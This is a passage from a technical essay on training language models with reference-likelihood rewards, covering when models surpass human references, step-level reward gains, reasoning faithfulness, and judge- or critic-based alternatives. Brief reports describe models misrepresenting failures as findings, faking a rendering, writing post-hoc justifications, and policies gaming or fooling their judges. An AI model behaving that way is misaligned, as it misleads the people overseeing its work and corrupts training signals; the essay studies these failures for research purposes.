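Part of the argument seems not to apply to VR-CLI, because its policy writes only the plan and a frozen model writes the chapter. If the novelist deserves 6 out of 10 for plot and 6 for prose, and the frozen model deserves 4 and 8, a policy that learned to plan as well as the novelist would lead to chapters worth 6 and 8, which is better than either the novelist or the frozen model would produce alone.

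The ceiling still applies to the plan. Freezing the scorer doesn't change how the two traces in the example rank, so a brilliant plot that makes the published chapter less likely gets a lower reward than an ordinary one that makes it more likely. The frozen writer adds a second limit, because its prose never improves.

Plan and prose are harder to separate than this suggests. When Gurung and Lapata's annotators compared chapters from trained plans with chapters written without a plan, they preferred the trained version about 80% of the time for creativity and for language, but 53% for plot and 47% for characters. One would expect a better plan to help most with plot. Each figure comes from at most 20 judgements, so these differences may be noise. Preferences were more even in the comparison with untrained plans, ranging from 59% for language to 71% for creativity.

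The references also influence the wording. Gurung and Lapata measured what share of a generated chapter's words occur in the same order in the published one. It was 28.2% with an untrained plan, 30.6% with a trained plan and 30.8% after SFT. Overlap in common words is a crude measure and the differences are small, but training the plan alone moved the text about as close to the novelist's as directly training the model that writes the chapter.

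A direct test would pair a trained planner with a much stronger story generator and ask readers to compare the result with the published chapter. Gurung and Lapata suggest using strong story generators in future work. Their own generated chapters were far too weak for there to be any question of surpassing the published ones.

### Carrying skills to harder tasks

The ceiling argument applies to prompts that have references, but a trainer may care more about what the model does on other prompts. People learn mathematics from solved exercises and sometimes later prove theorems that the textbook's author couldn't, so perhaps the model can likewise surpass its references' authors on those other prompts.

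Experiments on *weak-to-strong generalization* offer some encouraging evidence. In these experiments, a weak model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, with a method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. GPT-4 could outperform its supervisor because it already had a good deal of knowledge about the tasks, and the labels mainly served to specify which task to do.

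That result only partly applies to references. Burns and colleagues recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, their closest task to judging open-ended work. In some settings the student also began to copy the teacher's errors as training continued, so stopping early gave better results. A likelihood reward probably has the same problem. A short run may bring out the model's existing ability to write proofs, but longer training teaches it to write them the way these particular authors do.

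In *easy-to-hard generalization*, the supervision is correct but covers only easier problems. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal et al., 2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard questions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu et al., 2024) trained reward models on the easier levels of MATH and used them to score solutions to the harder levels.

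The second experiment shows a disadvantage of references. A reference-likelihood reward needs a reference for every prompt, so it can't be used to train on problems that nobody has solved. The policy can apply its skills to these harder problems, but it gets no further training signal from them. A reward model can score attempts at them, though perhaps inaccurately, so training can continue.

More recent results suggest that improvement depends on how far new problems are from the training problems. *OMEGA* (2025) trained Qwen models on families of mathematics problems. The models improved clearly on harder versions of the same problems, much less on problems that combined skills learned separately, and hardly at all on problems that required an unfamiliar strategy. The training rewarded correct answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about reference-likelihood rewards. But surpassing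 an expert often requires finding an unfamiliar strategy, which is where the models improved least.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports similar evidence from machine-learning research. In its evaluation, recent frontier models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. They had learned from enormous amounts of human research and from many tasks with verifiers, but the skills they gained evidently did not carry over well to this task. However, the evaluation compared the models with only one human method, and a fairly demanding one.

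None of this tests likelihood rewards directly, but a direct test would be simple to run. A trainer could apply the log-probability reward to the easier levels of MATH and test the model on the hardest level, treating the people who wrote the easy references as if they could not solve harder problems.

### Where human references stand now

The ceiling matters only once a model gets near it, and how near models are depends heavily on the task. In 2025, Gurung and Lapata's models were far below it at writing novel chapters, since readers almost always preferred the published ones. But those models were small, so the result isn't evidence of how close current frontier models are.

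For written answers to health questions, the models may have caught up with physicians the same year. HealthBench (Arora, Wei et al., 2025) asked physicians to write answers to its test conversations, and some of them could see answers from AI models. Those physicians improved on the answers from September 2024 models but not on the answers from April 2025 models. Physicians working without AI answers scored lower than the models.

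A model graded those answers against rubrics, which tend to favor completeness, and physicians don't usually write long replies to chat messages. The result therefore doesn't mean the models were better doctors. But a trainer who commissioned such answers as references in 2025 could have paid for text that scored worse than what the model already wrote.

Results on GDPval, the set of professional tasks described earlier, have moved in the same direction. The share of products that graders rated at least as good as the human professional's rose from 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 to the 70.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and later models are stronger still. By the graders' judgment, about seven in ten of the professionals' products would have been no better as references than GPT-5.2's own work.

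Models have clearly surpassed experts in some technical work. *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reports that the model wrote better programs than human experts for 86 of 100 scientific problems. Each agent started from a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it before hidden tests scored the result. Three other models also beat the experts on some tasks. Training any of these models toward the expert programs would probably make it worse at the tasks where it beat the experts.

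#### Work where people are still ahead

Results differ on less tidy work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October test in which the research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff, and that a human employee who submitted any of this work would have had to revise it.

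Some of the errors were obvious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer produced a clean one.

The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt.

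These results are compatible with GDPval's. GDPval supplies the instructions and files for each task, and the model only has to match one professional's finished product. Epoch AI's tasks require the model to gather context and produce work that is usable without repair. A report can win a side-by-side comparison and still contain an error that its buyer would have to fix. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, where employees presumably have the greatest advantage.

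Freelance work lies between the two. The news site The Decoder reports that AI agents could complete 16% of a set of freelance projects at professional quality, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. Each project got up to 24 hours of computing time, and a second agent criticized the first agent's work so that the first could revise it.

This pattern is fairly good news for reference-likelihood rewards. Models have the least left to learn from human references where tests can measure the result, and trainers don't need a likelihood reward there anyway. Human references still seem to be better than model output in open-ended work that calls for judgment, which is where verifiers are missing. That advantage may not last long. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates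 that step. Staff-made charts were useful references until then. A trainer who pays for references today should expect some of them to go out of date in the same way, task by task.

### How a trainer would notice

A trainer can't tell from the reward when a model has caught up with its references. A low likelihood can mean that the policy's answer is worse than the reference, better, or just different. Training also pulls the policy back toward the references, so the trainer wouldn't see the model surpass the people who wrote them. The likelihood of the references would keep rising or level off, as it does in a successful run, while the quality of the answers stopped improving or fell.

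It is therefore best to check before training, by having people compare the untrained model's answers with the references without knowing which is which. If they prefer the model's answers, or can't choose, training toward those references is unlikely to help. Xu and colleagues may have run into this problem when SFT on scientists' real revisions made their model worse at revising paragraphs. We can't tell, because they didn't report whether the judge preferred the scientists' revisions to those the model wrote before SFT.

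When the gap between the model and its references is large, a few comparisons are enough. If people prefer the reference in 18 of 20 pairs, the trainer can safely go ahead. When the two are close, distinguishing a true preference of 55% from an even split requires about 400 comparisons. For professional work like GDPval's, where each comparison takes over an hour, that is more than 400 hours of expert time. Sorting the comparisons by type of task also helps, because a model that wins 40% overall may be winning nearly all the routine tasks and losing the rest. In that case, the trainer can drop the routine references and keep the others.

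It would be much cheaper to have a model make these comparisons, but models tend to favor their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less biased in this way, and sometimes more so. Hong saw the same tendency in Epoch AI's tests, where models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model judge chose the model's answer in 60% of the pairs on which human judges split evenly, a trainer who trusted it would conclude that the references were obsolete while they were still useful.

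Judges can also miss faults that take effort to find. In the freelance test, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D design, and The Decoder notes that catching this required opening the model file and inspecting its geometry. An AI judge that looked only at the picture might well have preferred the fake to an honest human reference.

A second check uses the policy's own answers during training. People rank pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the trainer counts how often the likelihood reward agrees with them. In the simple model above, agreement falls to 50% when the policy's average attempt matches the reference in quality, then keeps falling. Gurung and Lapata made a similar measurement, finding a correlation of 0.33 between likelihood gain and readers' preferences. Repeating it every few hundred steps would show whether the correlation was shrinking. Low agreement is ambiguous by itself,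 because a reward that responds mostly to style would also agree with people about half the time. A drop from high agreement is more informative, and agreement clearly below 50% would mean the reward was favoring worse answers.

Some tasks also have an independent measure of quality. If a dataset contains programs, the trainer can hold back a set with hidden tests, train on the references without using the tests, and stop when the test scores begin to fall. These scores mainly measure programming ability, because a model can surpass its references in coding months before it does in planning research.

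The point at which the model overtakes the experts is hardest to detect on work that the experts struggle to judge. If they split evenly between the model's research plan and a colleague's, the two plans may be equally good, or the experts may be guessing. One way to find out is to include some pairs in which one plan is a copy of the other with a serious flaw added. If the experts often fail to prefer the original, their even split on the real pairs is very weak evidence that the model has caught up.

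## What the reward says about the reasoning itself

Reference-likelihood rewards score the reasoning trace and ignore the policy's own answer, but they measure only one of at least four ways a trace can be good. This limits their promise when experts can't tell whether an answer is good and might hope to check the reasoning behind it instead.

- A trace is *predictive* if it makes the reference more probable.
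- It is *valid* if each step is true or follows from earlier ones.
- It is *used* if the model's answer depends on it.
- It is *legible* if a person could follow it well enough to check it.

The reward measures whether a trace is predictive, but not whether it is legible, valid, or used. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes models that guess an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. That justification may be legible and even valid, but the model didn't use it to reach the answer. Reasoning in private shorthand could be valid and used but not legible. Human annotators for *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of how well models find mistakes in mathematical reasoning, found faulty steps in solutions with correct final answers.

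### A false step that earns the most

Suppose a bag holds 16 red balls and 48 blue ones, and the question is how likely you are to draw a red one. The reference answer is "1/4". The table shows an invented trace, with the probability that a scorer would assign to the reference answer if the trace stopped at each point.

| Text added | Valid? | Probability of "1/4" | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
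| (Question only) | | 0.30 | |
| "There are three blue balls for every red one." | Yes | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| "The bag holds 64 balls, so the chance is 16/64." | Yes | 0.30 | +0.69 |
| "Cancel the 6 in 16 with the 6 in 64, leaving 1/4." | No | 0.90 | +1.10 |

The first step is true, but it halves the reference's probability because "three for every one" makes the model more likely to answer 1/3. The last step is invalid because a fraction can't be simplified by cancelling matching digits. The same trick would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Here it happens to give the right answer, so it has the largest gain. A trace that correctly divided both numbers by 16 would probably earn about the same reward.

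*SHAPE* (2026) bases step rewards on a value it calls "reasoning potential" and interprets a rise in this value as a sign that the reasoning is closing the logical gap to the solution. In the example, however, the reference's probability rises most at the step that contains no logic.

A fall can be equally misleading. The first step of the trace would have been the key to the solution if the trace had continued with "so one ball in every four is red". *GPRM* (2026) notes that some steps prove useful only in hindsight, and its method evaluates each step using the whole trace.

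### Adding up the gains

Scoring each step by its likelihood gain looks like a way to supervise the reasoning more closely. If $z_{\le k}$ is the trace up to and including step $k$, and $z_{<k}$ is the trace before it, then the gains over all $K$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log\pi(a^\star\mid x,z_{\le k})-\log\pi(a^\star\mid x,z_{<k})\right]=\log\pi(a^\star\mid x,z)-\log\pi(a^\star\mid x)$$

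Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. This is called a telescoping sum. In the example,

$$-0.69+0.69+1.10=1.10=\log\frac{0.90}{0.30}$$

The step gains add up to the likelihood gain of the whole trace, because the intermediate terms cancel. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses the same cancellation with a different score for reasoning, and concludes that intermediate steps need not be scored. Step gains can still change training if each one affects only the tokens near it, but they add no information about whether the total gain came from honest reasoning.

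The cancellation does prevent one kind of cheating. A policy can't increase the total by raising a doubt and then settling it, because the fall cancels the rise. A method that counted only the rises would credit the example with 1.79 nats, and the policy could increase its reward by adding detours.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by crediting a step only when it raises the reference's log-probability above its previous best. In the example, this rule gives the two valid steps nothing and the false one all 1.10 nats. The paper also averages over the reference's tokens, which scales every gain equally. It applies step rewards only when the final answer is correct, but that wouldn't help here because the example's final answer is correct.

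Their main aim was to shorten reasoning, and step gains seem well suited to that. Most steps in the traces they examined contributed little or nothing, and only 4% had a gain above 0.5. Training with a penalty on low-gain steps shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 64.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, while accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. The model evidently didn't need most of the removed text, but some of it might have been useful to a reader. For example, a line that rechecks a calculation adds almost nothing to the answer's probability if the model is already confident, so the penalty discourages it.

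### What a gain measures

Bayes' rule gives another way to read a step's gain. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, show that for a step $z_k$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a^\star\mid x,z_{\le k})}{\pi(a^\star\mid x,z_{<k})}=\log\frac{\pi(z_k\mid x,a^\star,z_{<k})}{\pi(z_k\mid x,z_{<k})}$$

The right-hand side is how much likelier the step becomes if the writer already knows the answer. The false step's gain of 1.10 nats means that knowing the answer makes the step three times as likely. That seems about right, since someone who knew the answer was 1/4 would be more willing to accept a bad argument for it.

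Yoon and colleagues prove that when a model has seen the answer, its reasoning steps raise the answer's probability on average. They take this as support for rewarding such increases, on the assumption that a capable model reasons faithfully toward an answer it has seen. But the proof doesn't depend on that assumption. It would apply equally to a model that makes up justifications for whatever answer it is given, so it can't show that steps that raise the probability are valid.

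Their measurements are better evidence. Traces that reached the correct answer had a larger share of steps with positive gains than traces that didn't. Among the correct traces, the share was larger for those GPT-5 judged coherent than for those it judged spurious. When GPT-5 compared two steps, it also tended to pick the one with the higher gain as more critical. In one trace, the step that introduced Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, gained 4.83 nats. Gains therefore carry some information about the quality of reasoning, but these are tendencies across many steps, so a high gain doesn't guarantee that a particular step is sound.

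Adding step gains to a verifier's reward raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.0 points for three models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, about nine-tenths of the improvement came from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose by 13.3 points, or only four problems. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the reasoning steps became sounder.

*GeneralThinker* assigns credit to individual tokens, giving more to those that are more probable when the model has the answer in its prompt. Without limits on these adjustments, training became unstable, and average accuracy on general benchmarks was 34.3%, compared with 36.4% for the likelihood reward alone. With limits, it reached 37.0%. The paper acknowledges that the signal may not reflect what each token contributed and may favor cues that simply reveal the answer.

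#### Comparing steps with a model solution

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, warn that rewarding only the answer's likelihood can lead models to take shortcuts based on flawed logic. Their method scores a step by how much it raises the probability of a later part of a model solution. The policy writes the candidates for that solution with the answer in its prompt, and the program picks the one that makes the answer most probable. A solution that cancels the 6s could be picked, and the policy would then be rewarded for steps that lead toward it.

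Checking only whether steps are valid has the opposite problem, because it rewards correct steps that add nothing. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes rewarding each sentence that a checking model found faithful to the source text. The policy learned to write correct but uninformative sentences, so the method also needed a penalty for them.

#### Whether step-level credit is worth having

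Even accurate step scores may not improve a model much. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored steps by sampling several continuations from each partial solution and counting how many ended correctly. After the same number of updates, the model trained with these scores was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained only on final answers. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, and with equal training time the model trained with step scores was 7.8 points less accurate.

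Likelihood gains don't need continuations, so the compute that continuations take isn't an argument against using likelihood gains. Singh and colleagues also tried a low-compute predictor of success that needed no continuations, which may be a closer comparison. With equal numbers of generated tokens, its results were within 2 points of ordinary training.

### When long traces earn similar rewards

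The reward for a whole trace may also become less informative as traces get longer. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write eight responses to each of 128 questions from MMLU-Pro and 128 from GPQA-Diamond. They then measured how probable the reference was after each trace. As traces got longer, the rewards for traces ending in right and wrong answers converged, and rewards within each group of eight varied less. They call this *posterior concentration*.

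GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so two traces that earn 0.501 and 0.499 get the same advantages, +1 and −1, as two that earn 0.9 and 0.1, even though the smaller difference may be noise.

Kao and colleagues explain the effect with something like the law of large numbers. Likely and unlikely word choices average out over a long text, so long traces of the same length tend to have similar log-probabilities per token. Text also tends to become more predictable as it continues. They argue that adding the reference to a long trace therefore changes the total log-probability by about the same amount, regardless of the trace.

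This argument also assumes that the differences peculiar to each trace have a vanishing effect on the reference's probability. For two traces of equal length, this assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and Kao and colleagues leave open when it holds. Question difficulty might explain some of the pattern instead. *ProcessBench* reports that models write more steps for harder problems, and on a hard question every trace may leave the reference improbable. Consistent with this, concentration was more common on questions where the model was uncertain before it started reasoning. Comparing long and short traces for the same question would help separate the two explanations. The responses were also limited to 1,536 tokens, which is short for a current reasoning model.

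The proposed fix, RLCPR, has two parts. Before the policy writes any traces, the program estimates how uncertain the policy is about each question and skips 70% of the most uncertain questions, 45% of the middle ones and 20% of the least uncertain. Later, if all the traces in a group are long and earn nearly equal rewards, the program penalizes the longer ones.

This improved six of seven benchmarks by 0.9 to 4.0 points over RLPR on the same model and raised the average from 56.2% to 58.0%. After 320 training steps, it had also generated 62% fewer tokens. But accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 43.4% to 40.7%. Kao and colleagues suggest that favoring easier questions and shorter traces may have limited what the model learned about problems that need extended reasoning. The fix mostly avoids long traces and doesn't make the likelihood a better way to distinguish between them, so it does little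 to help oversee long, difficult reasoning.

### Whether the model uses its trace

Some of the best evidence on whether training makes models use their reasoning comes from ordinary rewards for correct answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured it by cutting each trace short and making the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's original answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, then the *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) is

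$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR near zero means that the model would have given the same answer with almost any part of the trace missing.

Their other measure, *Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR), is closer to a measure of legibility. A program deletes the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o-mini uses what remains to reach an answer, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test, since a trace can pass with steps missing. SR also doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid. The trace about the bag would probably pass, because a reader who follows it and cancels the 6s in 16/64 gets 1/4 with or without the question.

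They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning was about 5 points more accurate on average than the model that reasoned. On the rest, the model that reasoned was 18 points ahead. The most extreme case was a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle. By the end of training, its entire trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

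CIR and SR can also rise during training. On the hardest level of MATH, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Training seems to preserve reasoning when the model needs it to find the answer. On eight tasks where both measures were close to zero, SFT on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward generally improved both, with little change in accuracy. However, computing SR during training requires a second model to read the traces.

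#### How far this applies to likelihood rewards

A likelihood reward also does little to make the model depend on its reasoning trace when the reference is already probable without one, because every trace then earns nearly the same reward.

The trainer can still use the likelihood gain to measure whether a trace mattered, which a correct answer doesn't show. Suppose two traces each give their reference a probability of 0.97, but the references would have had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 without them. Both traces get the same probability reward, but only the second makes much difference. This comparison is much like CIR with a single cut before the first token, using the reference in place of the model's answer. Group-relative training cancels the no-trace score, so it doesn't favor traces that matter, but the trainer can still record that score.

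The choice of scorer probably matters too. A policy that scores itself may stop relying on its trace, as in the proof experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, where traces shrank to almost nothing. It could also develop a shorthand that nobody else can read. VR-CLI's frozen scorer should discourage both, because the original model must be able to use the policy's plan. Measuring CIR and SR after training with each kind of scorer would test these predictions.

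### Using the gains to guide a reader

The reward is therefore weak oversight of the reasoning process. It favors traces that lead toward an answer people have accepted, regardless of how they get there. Step gains could still help a person decide what to read first in a long trace, because a large jump marks a step where the model's likelihood for the reference answer changed sharply. In the example, the largest jump is at the bad cancellation.

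A reader who looked only at the jumps would miss errors that don't cause a jump. If a plan for a drug trial assumes that side effects appear within a month, and whoever wrote the reference assumed the same, stating that assumption is unlikely to lower the reference's probability and might even raise it. If no expert could have written the plan, there is no suitable reference from which to calculate the gains, so the reader has to check every step without them.

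## Combining references with judges, critics and human explanations

A likelihood reward measures how well the policy predicts the words of a reference. A teacher can use a model essay more flexibly, to check a fact or see how thorough an answer should be, and still give full marks to a student who argues the case another way. Several training methods try to use references like this. They grade the policy's own answer, so a valid proof by contradiction needn't score lower because the reference uses induction, but most of them need a judge, which likelihood rewards avoid.

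### Judges that read the reference

The most direct approach is to show a judge the reference and have it choose between two answers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using 11 open-weight models as judges and five datasets in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. Most of the datasets had no human-written references, so GPT-4o, which is stronger than any of the judges, wrote the references.

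| What the judge received | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% |
| A reference, with little guidance (two older prompts) | 74.0% and 74.8% |
| A reference, and instructions to pick the more similar answer | 77.7% |
| A reference, and instructions to use it in picking the better answer | 79.1% |

Giving the judge a reference did little by itself. Telling the judge to pick the answer more similar to it produced 4.0 of the 5.4 points gained, so resemblance to a good answer was a decent guide to quality on these datasets. This is mildly encouraging for likelihood rewards, although a judge can recognize similarities in meaning that a likelihood would miss.

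References helped weak judges most. With the best prompt, Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama 3 8B from 72.3% to 77.5%. Llama 3.1 70B barely improved, from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B got slightly worse. Presumably a reference helps when it contains something the judge would have missed, and GPT-4o's answers contained little of that for the strongest judges. When Shi and colleagues gave frontier models human-edited references, all of them became more accurate. That evidence is narrower, because the test used a single dataset of deliberately misleading pairs.

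The best prompt also partly restores the ceiling, because it instructs the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. A policy that noticed something important the author had missed could therefore lose to one that didn't. A trainer could delete that instruction, but it probably also protects against padding.

#### Training with such a judge

Shi and colleagues then trained two models on 60,000 general instructions. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, wrote a reference for each instruction, at a total cost of about $40. They first trained each model on these references with SFT. The model then wrote five answers to each instruction and compared all ten pairs itself, with the reference in view. The answers it judged best and worst became a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

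The scores below come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, on which a strong model compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO by word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
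| SFT, then DPO by self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO by self-judging with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| SFT, then DPO by a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Showing the judge the reference added between 2.3 and 5.6 points, but most of the improvement came from other parts of the training. Of the 48 points that Llama gained on AlpacaEval, 29 came from SFT and 14 from self-judging without a reference. Still, the final models roughly matched those trained with a separate reward model, which requires many preference labels to build.

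The experiment didn't include a likelihood reward. The closest thing to one was the word-overlap score, which trailed the judge with a reference by 7 to 19 points. This supports the idea that exact wording is a poor target, but counting shared words is much cruder than measuring likelihood.

For Qwen, the reference helped clearly on coding and mathematics but much less on creative tasks. This is a drawback for extending oversight, since coding and mathematics already have verifiers. The trained models also scored below DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references and scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so the results don't show whether a trained model can surpass the one that wrote its references.

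The policy judged itself here, but the judging took place before DPO began, so the policy couldn't make the judge more lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), the policy kept judging itself as it trained, and it learned to approve nearly everything. The measured reward went up while accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can grade, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

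### A critic that learns to spot the expert

Cai and colleagues train the judge along with the policy, using nothing but the references. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), is a game between two players. The policy reads a question, reasons and writes an answer. The critic then sees the question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and reasons about which is which. It can also declare a tie. One model plays both parts. On the mathematical tasks the payoffs were:

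| The critic's verdict | Critic earns | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |

The tie option matters most when the policy's answers become hard to distinguish from the expert's. The critic's average reward is then 0.5 for a guess and 0.55 for a tie, so it should guess only when it is more than 55% sure. A policy as good as the expert gets a steady 0.6 from ties, whereas without the option it would receive 1 or 0 at random and its updates would be mostly noise. In one run on mathematics problems, the critic's tie rate settled at about 70%. Removing the option lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%.

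As is usual when training against a judge, the policy in this game learns tricks to fool the critic. Cai and colleagues found that it cycled through a fixed set of them, returning to old ones once the critic could no longer detect them. They therefore drew half of the critic's training examples from a store of the policy's past answers. Without that store, accuracy fell to 35.4%, and the critic eventually output a tie every time.

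#### How it compared with a likelihood reward

The comparison included SFT, a likelihood reward and, for tasks that had one, a verifier. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter model for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and a 7-billion-parameter model for poetry and DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems. The poetry figure is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one.

| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
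|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

Cai and colleagues report that RARO beat the best alternative without a verifier by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on a second task and 19.1 on poetry. On the second task, that alternative was the likelihood reward. On Countdown and poetry it was SFT, and the likelihood reward trailed RARO by 52.2 and 21.1 points.

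Those two gaps probably overstate how bad likelihood rewards are. The team tried two versions and reported the better one for each task. The first multiplied the reference's log-probability by 0.1 and cut the result off at −1, so every reference with a log-probability below −10 got the same reward. At one nat per token, that includes any poem longer than ten tokens, so every trace would tie and the policy would learn nothing. The second version used the inverse of perplexity, which avoids this problem. But the team describes both versions only as reward functions, which suggests that it left out the SFT part of the gradient. On Countdown, SFT alone reached 40.7%, so including that part might have closed much of the gap.

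DeepMath is the fairer test, because its short answers suit a likelihood reward. The likelihood reward was the best alternative to RARO there at all three model sizes, but RARO beat it by 3.6, 6.0 and 8.2 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Each training step took 32% longer with RARO than with a verifier, and on Countdown RARO also needed more steps.

After training, the critic can also run a knockout tournament among several answers to the same question, and the results give some evidence of its accuracy. With 16 answers, the tournament raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. A tournament among poems left the win rate at 25.0%, although GPT-5's average score for the winning poems rose slightly, from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. The critic was evidently much more useful for choosing between mathematical answers than between poems. Training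 on poetry was also less stable, with both players' rewards swinging up and down.

#### When the policy is better than the expert

The critic is prompted to find the correct answer or compare the quality of two poems, but it is rewarded for identifying the expert's work. These goals agree as long as the expert's work is better. Suppose the policy learns to write two kinds of poem. The first kind is indistinguishable from the published poems, so the critic declares a tie and the policy receives a reward of 0.6. The second kind is better than the published poems, but different enough that the critic correctly attributes it to the policy 90% of the time. The policy then receives only 0.1 on average, so training makes the better poems rarer.

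Cai and colleagues derive RARO from maximum likelihood on the expert answers, the same goal as SFT, and use the critic because summing over every possible trace is impractical. Any answer that could pass for an expert's does well, so the model doesn't need to match one reference's wording, but it is still limited by the quality of the expert answers.

In practice the critic begins as an ordinary language model with some ability to judge quality, so it may reward better answers for a while. But it gets no reward when it picks a better answer that came from the policy, so it gradually learns to stop picking such answers. This conflict could already have begun in the poetry experiment, where GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem in a quarter of pairs. Freezing the critic would preserve its ability to judge quality, but the policy could then use any trick the critic hadn't yet learned to reject.

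### Turning references into rubrics

A rubric separates what a reference contains from how its author worded it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model the question and the reference and has it write the rubric. The criteria cover essential facts, reasoning, completeness and optional points of style, as well as common mistakes, which a good reference wouldn't contain. The prompt describes the reference as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, and instructs the model to use it only as guidance. During training, a judge checks the policy's answers against the criteria, so it doesn't have to decide for itself what a good answer is.

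*Compute as Teacher* (2025) applies the same idea to model-written references. In its example, the reference recommends dietary changes, exercise and medical follow-up. A rubric based on it can check for each recommendation, whatever the order or wording, and the reward is the share of criteria that a judge marks as met.

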